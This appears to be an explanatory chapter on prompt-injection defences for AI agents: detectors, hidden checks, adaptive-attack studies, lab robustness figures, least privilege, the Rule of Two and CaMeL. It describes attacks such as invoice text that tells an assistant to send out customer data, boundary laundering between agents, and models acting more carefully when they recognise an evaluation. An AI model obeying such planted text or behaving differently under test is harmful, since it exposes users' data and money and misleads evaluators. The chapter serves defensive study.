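Many defences of both kinds looked nearly perfect when their designers tested them on known attacks. In October 2025, researchers attacked 12 of them, tailoring the attacks to each defence, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The best models of 2026 resist attacks much better, though most of the evidence comes from their developers.

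### Four kinds of defence

An emailed invoice might contain an instruction for the assistant to send the customer list to an outside address. The operator can try to stop the assistant from complying without removing any of its tools.

Marking untrusted text, as spotlighting does in the LLMail-Inject challenge, takes the least effort. Prompt sandwiching repeats the owner's request after the email so that the model doesn't lose track of the request. Both methods work with any model, but neither can guarantee that the model will follow the owner's instructions instead of an attacker's.

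To train a model against attacks, developers collect examples in which a document contains a planted instruction, and pair each one with a response that ignores it. They then adjust the model's internal numbers to make that response more likely. In the invoice example, this would make the model less likely to produce a tool call that emails the customer list. The developers hope the model will learn a general rule about whose instructions to follow, rather than just how to recognise the examples.

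A detector is a separate, usually small, model that reads each email before the assistant does and scores how likely it is to be an attack. The operator chooses the score at which to block an email. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of legitimate emails, a firm that receives 1,000 legitimate emails and one malicious one each week will get about ten false alarms a week and catch at most one attack. A stricter setting catches subtler attacks but blocks more emails from customers.

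Hidden checks test how the email affects a model, using something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a model the email and a secret word, and asks it to repeat the word and ignore everything else. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the email has probably diverted it from this task, so the software blocks the email.

MELON, another hidden check, runs the assistant twice:

1. In the normal run, the assistant works on the owner's request, and the software records every tool call it makes.
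2. In the second run, the software replaces the owner's request with a harmless one, which is to summarise what the tools returned.
3. The software compares the two sets of tool calls. A request for a summary gives the assistant no reason to email the customer list, so if it tries to do so in both runs, the instruction probably came from the invoice.

### Why it matters who moves last

An operator has to install a defence before the attack arrives. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, observes how it responds and changes the attack accordingly. If the designers have published their method, the attacker can often practise on a copy. In a static test, by contrast, the attacks are written before the defence and stay fixed.

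An invented example shows how much the order can matter. Each figure is the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeds:

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 2% | 90% | 30% |
| Defence 2 | 40% | 5% | 85% |
| Defence 3 | 35% | 40% | 38% |

If the test collection contains only attack A, Defence 1 looks excellent and Defence 3 looks poor. But an attacker who knows that the operator uses Defence 1 will choose attack B and succeed 90% of the time. The operator does better with Defence 3, which no attack beats more than 40% of the time. If *S*(*d*, *a*) is the success rate of attack *a* against defence *d*, the operator wants the defence that achieves

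min over *d* of (max over *a* of *S*(*d*, *a*)),

which is the lowest worst case. If the defender could choose after seeing the attack, the attacker's best option would be attack C, and Defence 1 would hold it to 30%. Moving last is therefore worth ten percentage points here.

Cryptographers have long assumed that an enemy knows how their system works and has plenty of computing power. A good cipher stays secure anyway, because breaking it would take more computation than anybody can perform. None of the four kinds of defence has a comparable guarantee.

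An operator can also change its defences in response to a new attack. Microsoft changed Copilot after EchoLeak, and attackers then had to find a different method. A defence described in a paper stays the same after publication, as does a model that a firm downloads and never updates.

### Twelve defences attacked again

For the 2025 study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used automated attackers that revised their text after each result, and also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. Their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have to defend their own models against these attacks. They later published the study at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference.

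Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than static ones. On AgentDojo, the static attacks included in the benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% on the same benchmark, and adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

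Ten of the 12 defences dealt with prompt injection:

| Defence | Kind | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
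| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Every case tested |
| MELON | Hidden check | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

These percentages are shares of test cases, and the attacker could try many versions of the text in each one. The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks beat them at least 96% of the time. The tests differed from one defence to another, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is the best of the ten.

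In tests with the open model Llama-3.3-70B, an attacker who knew nothing about MELON's hidden second run still succeeded 76% of the time. Knowing the design raised this to 95%. Secrecy therefore stopped about a fifth of the attacks, but attackers can learn the design from the paper.

The detectors failed mainly because many of the successful texts didn't look harmful. A detector that saw them out of context could not have flagged them without also flagging many legitimate documents. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against careless attackers, who may be the majority. They were less positive about marking and repeating text. The same types of attack succeeded with and without these defences.

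On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the competition's human participants together succeeded in all of them. The participants had limited information about the systems, but still produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching. A defence that withstands an automated attacker may therefore still fail against a few hundred people.

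### What a 90% success rate means

These rates measure how often an attacker with very generous computing resources could eventually find a text that works, so they don't mean that nine out of ten hostile emails would get through. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing it would take. The automated attacker also received each detector's confidence score after every attempt, which a stranger emailing the small firm would never see.

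They allow the attacker so much computation because if a day's use of a cluster of ordinary processors is enough to beat a defence, it isn't hard to break in the way a cipher is. The cost of finding a working text also matters less if the attacker can use it against thousands of copies of the same product. But an expensive search might not be worth it for an attacker interested only in this firm's £1,200 printing bill.

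Nasr and colleagues give their main results for defences tested one at a time, whereas companies usually combine several. They write that their attacks also got past combinations of detectors. Combining defences did help in LLMail-Inject, where far fewer teams beat all the defences together than beat the classifier alone. The two results are compatible because attackers in that challenge had much less information.

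Researchers defending image-recognition programs went through the same cycle in the 2010s, publishing defences that others soon broke with variants of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that the designers of a defence should try as hard as they can to break it and report that they failed, though they add that even this doesn't prove the defence is secure. A near-zero attack success rate on a public collection of attacks is weak evidence of security, and in their experience the defences that reported such rates were often among the easiest to break.

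### Training against an attacker that also learns

Ordinary training on attacks has a weakness that follows from the order of moves. The developers fix the collection of attacks and train the model on it, and attackers then look for something outside the collection. An alternative is to let an attacker learn during the training:

1. An attacking model writes hostile emails and earns a reward whenever the defending model follows one.
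2. The defending model trains on the emails that worked. It earns a reward for finishing the owner's task without following them.
3. The attacking model trains again, now against the improved defender.
4. The two repeat these steps until the attacker stops making progress or the budget runs out.

Training must reward the defending model for finishing its task. Otherwise, the model could learn to ignore all incoming mail, which would protect it from hostile emails but make it useless for paying invoices.

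CoER and CoDeL, two methods from September 2026, train the defender and the attacker together in this way. OpenAI uses its own trained attacker, GPT-Red, for a similar purpose.

The invented table above shows how this training can go wrong. Suppose the defender always adapts to the latest attack and forgets the earlier ones. Against attack A it learns Defence 1, so the attacker moves to attack B. The defender learns Defence 2, the attacker moves to attack C, and the defender returns to Defence 1. This cycle can repeat forever without the defender reaching Defence 3, which has the best worst case. If the developers train the defender against attacks B and C together, it has to do reasonably well against both, and Defence 3 becomes its best choice.

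Image recognition provides some evidence that the approach works. According to Nasr and colleagues, only training that searches for new attacks inside the training loop has given image classifiers meaningful robustness, and only against the range of attacks that the search covered. For images, an algorithm that needs little computation can search that range well. Hostile text is harder to search for, because a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. In the 2025 study, automated attackers still failed in 31% of the scenarios that people solved, and a model trained only against such an attacker would get no training on the attacks that people found there.

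Developers can also mislead themselves if they use the same attacker for training and the final test. A low attack success rate would then show that the model has learned to resist that attacker, but it is more useful to know how the model would fare against a new one. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their own attacks as a target. The most convincing test would use attackers who took no part in the training, including people.

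### Current figures across laboratories

Companies test their models on different attacks, so their figures are hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety update of 7 October, covers prompt injection separately from jailbreaks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol's robustness score was 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The indirect score matters more to the small firm. If the scores are shares of tests passed, the model failed about one direct test in 10,000 and one indirect test in 35.

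Anthropic's system card of 1 September describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injection. However, Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. That finding comes from a broader test of the model's behaviour, but it may be relevant to injection because a stranger's email might well claim that the owner has already approved a payment.

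The July card for Opus 5 allows a comparison between companies, because Anthropic ran the same Gray Swan attacks on several models. Opus 5 did best, at 2.0%. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded on some of the others, with the figure for Fable 5 taken from The Decoder:

| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
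| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The most resistant model from another company, Muse Spark, was about eight times as likely to fail as Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 20.0% was barely better than that of OpenAI's older model, and the less capable GPT-5.6 models did worse. Anthropic's result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because people had attacked that model in the competition that supplied the attacks. All of these attacks were fixed in advance, so the table ranks models only by their resistance to known attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

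Newer models are not always harder to attack. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's November system card, which reports that resistance to jailbreaks had regressed in both models. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. Jailbreaks are a different attack from indirect injection, but the regression shows that a gain in resistance in one version can be lost in the next.

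### How much screening adds

In many of its products, Anthropic uses small detectors, which it calls probes, to inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. Some products also have an "auto mode", in which a second classifier examines the model's tool calls and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. An attack does have to get past each layer, but both may fail on the same attack if an email routine enough to pass the probe leads to a tool call routine enough to pass the classifier.

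Anthropic's July coding tests with the automated attacker Shade, which used 40 scenarios, show what the probes contributed for other models:

| Model | Successful attempts, without and with probes | Broken scenarios, without and with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, extended reasoning | 7.03%, 2.09% | 23, 15 |
| Opus 4.8, no extended reasoning | 17.44%, 4.11% | 38, 26 |
| Sonnet 5, extended reasoning | 0.31%, 0.09% | 7, 5 |
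| Mythos 5, extended reasoning | 0.45%, 0.41% | 8, 11 |

The probes cut successful attempts by 70% to 76% on Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, but by only about 9% on Mythos 5, where the number of broken scenarios rose. That rise is probably chance, since the rates correspond to about 36 successful attempts without the probes and 33 with them. The attacks that succeeded against Mythos 5 may also have been the kind that probes miss, in which case the two layers tend to stop the same attacks.

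For Opus 4.8, screening reduced the number of successful attempts by a larger proportion than the number of scenarios that broke. With extended reasoning, screening stopped 70% of the successful attempts, but 15 of the 23 weak scenarios still broke at least once. Screening would therefore hinder a patient attacker less than the average suggests.

The models' ranking also depended on the test. Sonnet 5 resisted Shade in coding slightly better than Opus 5, but was about three times as likely to fail on the Gray Swan benchmark. An operator choosing a model would need results for the kind of work its assistant does.

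Shade wasn't fully adaptive in these coding tests because it had trained only against earlier models. It may therefore have been better at exploiting Opus 4.8's weaknesses than those of newer models. In the tests where models operated a computer through its screen, Shade trained directly on the test cases. It broke Opus 5 in one scenario without the probes and in one with them.

### Zero successes in the browser

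In the July card's tests of agents that work in a web browser, attack attempts succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 when the models used extended reasoning without screening. When Anthropic switched on its screening of inputs and actions, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios.

Each scenario allowed ten attempts, for a total of 1,290. A 3.7% success rate means about 48 attempts succeeded, so the model alone failed in at least five scenarios. A firm that ran Opus 5 in its own browser, without Anthropic's screening, could not rely on the zero success rate.

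Failure rates had already fallen quickly before the July test. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, failed in 80.41% of 148 browser scenarios, according to notes on a later Anthropic system card in *Section 8*. Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April, failed in only one of the 148, and in none with screening on. The July test used different scenarios, so these results don't form a single trend. But Mythos Preview's near-zero failure rate three months before Opus 5 makes the later result less likely to be a fluke.

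A zero in 129 scenarios doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose the scenarios were a random sample of everything the agent might do in a browser, and that a share *q* of all such scenarios could be broken. The chance of finding none in the sample would be

(1 − *q*)¹²⁹.

At *q* = 2.3%, this comes to about 5%, so a true rate of about one scenario in 43 would still produce a perfect result one time in 20. The calculation uses the 129 scenarios rather than the 1,290 attempts because successes tend to cluster in a few weak scenarios, as they did in Shade's other tests. Anthropic chose the scenarios rather than sampling them at random, and the small firm's payroll site may resemble none of them.

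Ten attempts are too few to reliably reveal a rare weakness. If each attempt in some scenario has a 1% chance of working, ten attempts reveal the weakness only about 10% of the time, while 200 attempts reveal it 87% of the time. Persistence can matter this much in practice. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Opus 4.6 while it was using a computer succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

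Anthropic also built the model, the screening and the test. It publishes more detail about its failures than it has to, which is a reason to take the figures seriously, but it can still overlook a weakness that outsiders would find. VentureBeat raises a related concern about the February model, Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had used under time pressure to fix problems in the software that evaluated the model itself.

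The July card had no results from people attacking Opus 5 directly. Anthropic had run live bug bounties in which participants tried to break its newest model, but it was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published the card. In Nasr's study, people succeeded where the automated search failed, so a test with human attackers is probably the most important one missing.

Tests may also become less informative as models get better at recognising them. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising that it was being evaluated, and expects evaluations to grow more misleading. If a model is more careful when a task looks like a test, it will resist a larger share of attacks in testing than in an ordinary inbox. Nobody has established how large this effect is for prompt injection.

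### Is the problem close to solved?

The optimistic view rests on the pace of improvement. The Decoder suggested in a headline that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in the browser. On computer use, the success rate of a single attack attempt fell 33-fold in about five months, from 17.8% with Opus 4.6 to 0.54% with Opus 5. Claude models have also done so well on most public benchmarks that Anthropic had to retire one and look for harder tests. If the success rate fell by a similar factor again, many attackers would probably find it easier to deceive the owner than the assistant.

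The Decoder also reports that OpenAI took a more cautious view in December 2025, acknowledging that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The underlying reason is that models read instructions and data in one sequence, and nothing published since has changed that. The history of the 12 defences is also a reason to distrust low attack success rates reported by a defence's own designers. But Anthropic's attackers were a much stronger test than a fixed list of old attacks, so Opus 5's results are better evidence than those defences had.

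The two sides partly mean different things by "solved". If it means a guarantee like the one a parameterised query gives, no amount of testing can provide it, and passing all 129 scenarios brings it no closer than passing 12 would. If it means that attacks fail often enough for the product to be reasonable to use, the answer depends on the task. One successful attack in 10,000 attempts may be acceptable for an assistant that sorts newsletters, but not for one that can empty a savings account.

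Simon Willison has objected to leaving the remaining risk with users. According to VentureBeat, after trying Cowork, an Anthropic agent for people who aren't programmers, he wrote that it was unfair to tell them to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. The objection still applies at a much lower failure rate, and it may even be stronger there, because an owner who has seen the assistant behave well for a year will have stopped watching.

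The case for optimism is strongest for browser work with the best model and its developer's screening. It doesn't extend to evidence poisoning, where the hostile page contains no instruction for a probe to flag, or to every product that uses a well-tested model. Fable 5 handed some difficult requests to the older Opus 4.8 because its safeguards had flagged them. The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that in the attack tests for Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, every successful break ran on the fallback model. An owner who pays for the most resistant model may therefore sometimes get a weaker one's protection.

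The small firm may not have the most resistant model. Its assistant's operator chooses the model and has a reason to pick a cheap one for routine email. In Anthropic's July comparison, results ranged from 2.0% for the best model to 43.9% for the worst, and both models were only months old. Before relying on a headline about Opus 5, the owner should ask the operator which model reads the firm's mail, whether screening is on, and who has tried to break through the model and screening together.

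## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Even if the small firm's operator uses the most resistant model and good screening, a hostile email may eventually take control of the model. The operator can prepare by assuming this has already happened and limiting what the model can reach.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested this approach with two small open models that were easy to fool, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model faced 156 attack scenarios, and they issued the tool call the attacker wanted in 64% and 84% of them, respectively. Separate software compared each call with the user's task before running it, and let the attack through in only 1.3% and 7.7% of the scenarios. The attacks were fixed, so a persistent attacker might do better, but the test shows that even when a model fails most of the time, most of its failures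 can be stopped before they cause harm.

### Least privilege

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, least privilege, is that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its current job. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) connects three more of the principles to agents: check every action, refuse any that no rule allows, and keep the checking software small enough to verify.

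Least privilege would close most of the assistant's 20 one-step attack paths. To summarise Monday's mail, it needs to read emails and attachments but needs none of its five consequential actions, so no path is left. To pay Friday's invoices, it needs the same two sources and the payment tool, which leaves two paths. A hostile invoice could still misdirect a payment, but it couldn't delete mail or change the supplier list.

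The bank login alone can't enforce this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions somebody has authorised there. Software between the assistant and the bank needs information about the current task.

Least privilege prevents an agent from taking steps that nobody foresaw. If a supplier's email links to an invoice instead of attaching it, the assistant can't open the link until the owner grants web access. The Frontier Model Forum describes granting permissions only when a task needs them and revoking them immediately afterwards, but notes that this is inconvenient for tasks that recur every day.

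### Dropping to the writer's privileges

A stricter rule, which David C recommends for its simplicity, came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger can email the firm but can't pay its bills or search its files, so the assistant shouldn't be able to do those things after reading a stranger's email.

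The idea resembles a 1977 security model by Kenneth Biba, in which a program that reads less trustworthy data loses the right to change more trustworthy data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves a related result for agents that fix their plan in advance. If, by the time the first untrusted text arrives, the software has permanently withdrawn every tool that an injected instruction could call, the injection can't leak anything that the plan wouldn't have disclosed anyway. The proof assumes that each injected instruction triggers a single call. It also covers only leaks, so it doesn't apply to an attack that makes the assistant pay the wrong account.

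The timing is strict because the assistant can act on an email at any point after reading it. If it reads a hostile email and loses its sending tool only after looking up the customer list, it can send the list out before the tool is withdrawn. Even if the tool is withdrawn before the lookup, the assistant may already have sent out customer data held in its memory.

The owner can avoid some of the inconvenience by changing the order of work, for example by having the assistant send the week's customer statements before it opens the inbox. Starting a new session can restore the assistant's permissions, but only if no notes carry over from the earlier session, because the assistant could have written them on instructions from a hostile email.

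### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) looks at combinations of permissions instead of the writer's identity. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

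An agent that needs all three shouldn't work unsupervised. At a minimum, its actions need approval from a person or validation by another reliable check. The rule extends the lethal trifecta from data theft to harmful actions such as payments and deletions.

The table shows what the privilege-drop rule and the Rule of Two would do to some of the assistant's tasks if the owner isn't there to approve anything:

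| Task | Privileges drop to the writer's | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the week's mail for the owner | Possible, with a fresh session for each email | Possible |
| Answer a new customer's question | Impossible, since a stranger can't send mail as the firm | Possible in a session without private data |
| Pay a regular supplier's emailed invoice | Impossible, since the supplier can't use the firm's account | Possible if the session reads mail only from trusted senders |
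| Pay a new supplier's emailed invoice | Impossible | Impossible |
| Send the accountant files that she asks for by email | Possible for files she may already open | Possible if the session reads mail only from trusted senders |

"Trusted senders" is a weak point in this table, because a thief may have broken into the printing company's mailbox. Meta also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning. It adds that the rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answer.

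Under both rules, an assistant that has read strangers' mail can't pay even a regular supplier on its own. The rules treat every action the model takes after reading as suspect, because nobody can tell which part of the text influenced which action. A system that tracked this influence could allow more actions.

### Paying an invoice with CaMeL

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google and ETH Zurich, proposed such a system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent into a planner model that can trigger tools but never sees untrusted content and a reader model that sees untrusted content but has no tools.

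Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts work together. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to pay this week's invoice from the printing company:

1. *Plan.* The planner sees the owner's request and a description of the tools, but no email. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, gets the amount from it, looks up the printer's account number in the supplier list, and pays.
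2. *Fetch.* An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It searches the inbox and stores the invoice without showing it to the planner. It also attaches a label recording where the invoice came from and who may read it.
3. *Read.* The interpreter passes the invoice to the reader and asks for the amount, which must be a number. Hidden text in the invoice says to email the customer list to an outsider. The reader may be fooled, but it has no email tool and can return only a number.
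4. *Track.* The interpreter labels the £1,200 as coming from an email and the account number as coming from the supplier list. Anything computed from a labelled value inherits its label.
5. *Check.* Before the payment runs, the interpreter applies a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, and then allows or refuses the call.
6. *Pay.* If the policy allows it, £1,200 goes to the account in the supplier list.

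The customer list isn't sent because the program has no step that sends it, and nothing in the invoice can add one. If the thief had changed the account number on the invoice, it would have had no effect, because the program takes the number from the supplier list. A parameterised query protects a database in a similar way.

Much depends on the policy. One of the example policies in *CaMeLoT* refuses any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. This would block payment of every emailed invoice, because the amount has to come from the email. The firm could instead use a policy that accepts an invoice amount if it matches an order on file and requires the owner's approval for the rest.

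A vaguer request makes the policy harder to write. If the owner asks the assistant to pay "this week's invoices", the suppliers' names also come from the emails. An account number looked up from one of those names inherits the email's label, so the strict policy blocks it even though the number is on the firm's list. A looser policy could allow any number on the list. An attacker might then trigger a payment to a real supplier the firm doesn't owe, but not to the attacker's own account.

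CaMeL checks each call as it comes up. Nikolaou and colleagues also check the whole program before it runs, so they can enforce rules about order, such as forbidding payment to a new number until somebody has confirmed it. If some route through the program breaks a rule, their software sends that route to the planner and requests a new program. The software simplifies loops to keep the check manageable, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

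### Results and costs

Narisetty and colleagues, citing the original paper, report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an agent without it. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

The CaMeL paper also describes ways to leak information indirectly, and tracking labels on values doesn't catch all of them. For example, if a program loads a certain web page only when the firm's bank balance is above £50,000, the page's owner can learn something about the balance from whether the page is visited.

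Another weakness appears when several agents work together. Suppose the firm's assistant and its bookkeeping agent both use CaMeL, and the assistant's program puts a summary of a stranger's email into a message to the bookkeeping agent. The bookkeeping agent treats the message as a request from its user, so its planner reads the stranger's words as trusted instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "boundary laundering". Its solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the labels attached to the data.

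They tested it in October 2026 on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. Each figure is the share of 949 test scenarios in which the attack succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
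| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents used boundary laundering. None of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, which shows that these fixed attacks were too weak to test the newest models properly. All the agents ran without policies, so the results show that attackers couldn't change the plan but don't rule out that they could corrupt the values in it.

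On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate for those two by less than one further point. Better models write better plans, so these losses may keep shrinking.

The drawbacks are greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has no access to the screen, so its plan has to cover every window that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports plans of 213 lines with roughly 40 branches, compared with about 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo. The paper's system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks.

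### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one of several ways to keep untrusted text away from decisions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six, all based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action:

| Pattern | How the firm might use it | What an attacker can still do |
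|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Trigger a listed action, if the attacker can write the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it opens the inbox | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model examines each file and answers only whether it is an invoice | Make a file that isn't an invoice count as one |
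| Dual LLM | The planner handles an address found in an email without seeing it | Supply a false address |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software turns a customer's question into a database search, then removes the question before the model answers | Influence which search runs |

None of these patterns gives the firm a general-purpose assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees if they are built on current language models, so they recommend building agents for particular jobs. The small firm might need one agent for invoices and another for customer enquiries, with different permissions.

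### False values, faulty rules and open-ended tasks

A fixed plan determines which steps run but doesn't ensure that the information in them is true. If the printing company's invoice lists £1,900 instead of £1,200 and no rule compares the amount with an order, CaMeL will pay £1,900. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes the same gap in a web agent whose reader may give only answers of a set type. Deceptive content can still lead the reader to give a wrong answer of the right type.

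False information can also lead an agent to take the wrong branch of its plan. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site without departing from the plan. Evidence poisoning also works, because an agent may not need to take any forbidden step to make a recommendation based on an invented test report.

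Policies can also contain mistakes. Aljumaily and colleagues wrote four increasingly strict sets of rules and tested each against 33 attack variants that would cause harm if they ran. A simple list of allowed tools let 27 variants through, basic checks on the tools' inputs let 18 through, more careful checks let six through, and rules tied to the specific task let one through. The basic and careful checks performed alike until the simulated attacker began varying the inputs, so a firm could easily mistake one for the other.

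Labels can be wrong too. If the owner copies a paragraph from a stranger's email into a request, the planner treats the stranger's words as the owner's. Narisetty and colleagues also note that FIDES, a published system, treats data as trusted if a programmer forgets to label it.

These designs struggle most with tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. If the owner says "Deal with whatever the accountant asks for in her email", the planner can't plan the steps before the email is read. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of CaMeL's failed tasks to this kind of problem, where the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. The system can ask the owner to approve the new step, but then its security depends on the owner's judgement.

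*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that such requests are also the easiest to attack. It compared tasks in which the user specified everything, tasks in which the agent had to find details such as an amount, and tasks in which the user let the content the agent read determine the action itself. Attacks succeeded much more often in the last group. An owner who delegates to save time will tend to make requests of this kind.

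### Adaptive tests in June 2026

Most of the evidence for these designs comes from static tests. The 12 defences in Nasr's study also looked strong in static tests before adaptive attackers broke them. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested whether Progent, which checks each tool call against rules for the current task, would fail in the same way. A language model writes Progent's rules and can extend them as the task proceeds, so the team aimed its adaptive attack at that model.

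The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B and worked on a selection of AgentDojo tasks. The figures are averages over three runs:

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the attack succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. But the team tried only one hand-written design, and its milder wording may have made the agent itself less likely to obey. The result is encouraging for Progent but far weaker than the evidence against the 12 defences. With Progent, the agent also completed about two-fifths fewer tasks and required about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

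*AutoDojo*, from the same month, covered ten defences and five models. Its automated attacker received only a success or failure signal for each attempt and had no information about which defence it faced. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five defences had kept the success rate of static attacks near zero. The adaptive attacks got past all of them except Progent, and raised the success rate against the detector PIGuard from zero to 28.0%. Ma and colleagues conclude that defences which restrict the agent's actions provide some protection, but that most of the ten either remained insecure or made the agent considerably less useful.

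### How often people approve without checking

Many of these designs ask a person when no rule covers a case. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the best evidence on how well this works. It reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 97% of its permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

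Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, in each session, changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real owner. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, a real owner would have to be several times as careful as these testers to be a dependable safeguard.

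Some users stop reading requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

A hijacked agent can also keep asking for approval. If the owner catches a bad request 90% of the time, the chance of approving at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the software refuses everything after the third request, the chance falls to 27%. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a fully hijacked agent that could repeat its requests always got a severe action past a human reviewer who grew tired when there were no fixed rules. With a reviewer who never tired, it still did so 92.6% of the time. They recommend fixed rules first, human review second,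 and a cap on the number of requests.

What the owner approves also matters. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* compares approving the use of a tool with approving an exact call. If the owner approves one payment without fixing its details, a hostile email can cause the assistant to send that payment to a thief, leaving the printer unpaid. If the owner approves only a payment of £1,200 to the printer's saved account, any other payment fails. Payment mandates apply the same principle to purchases.

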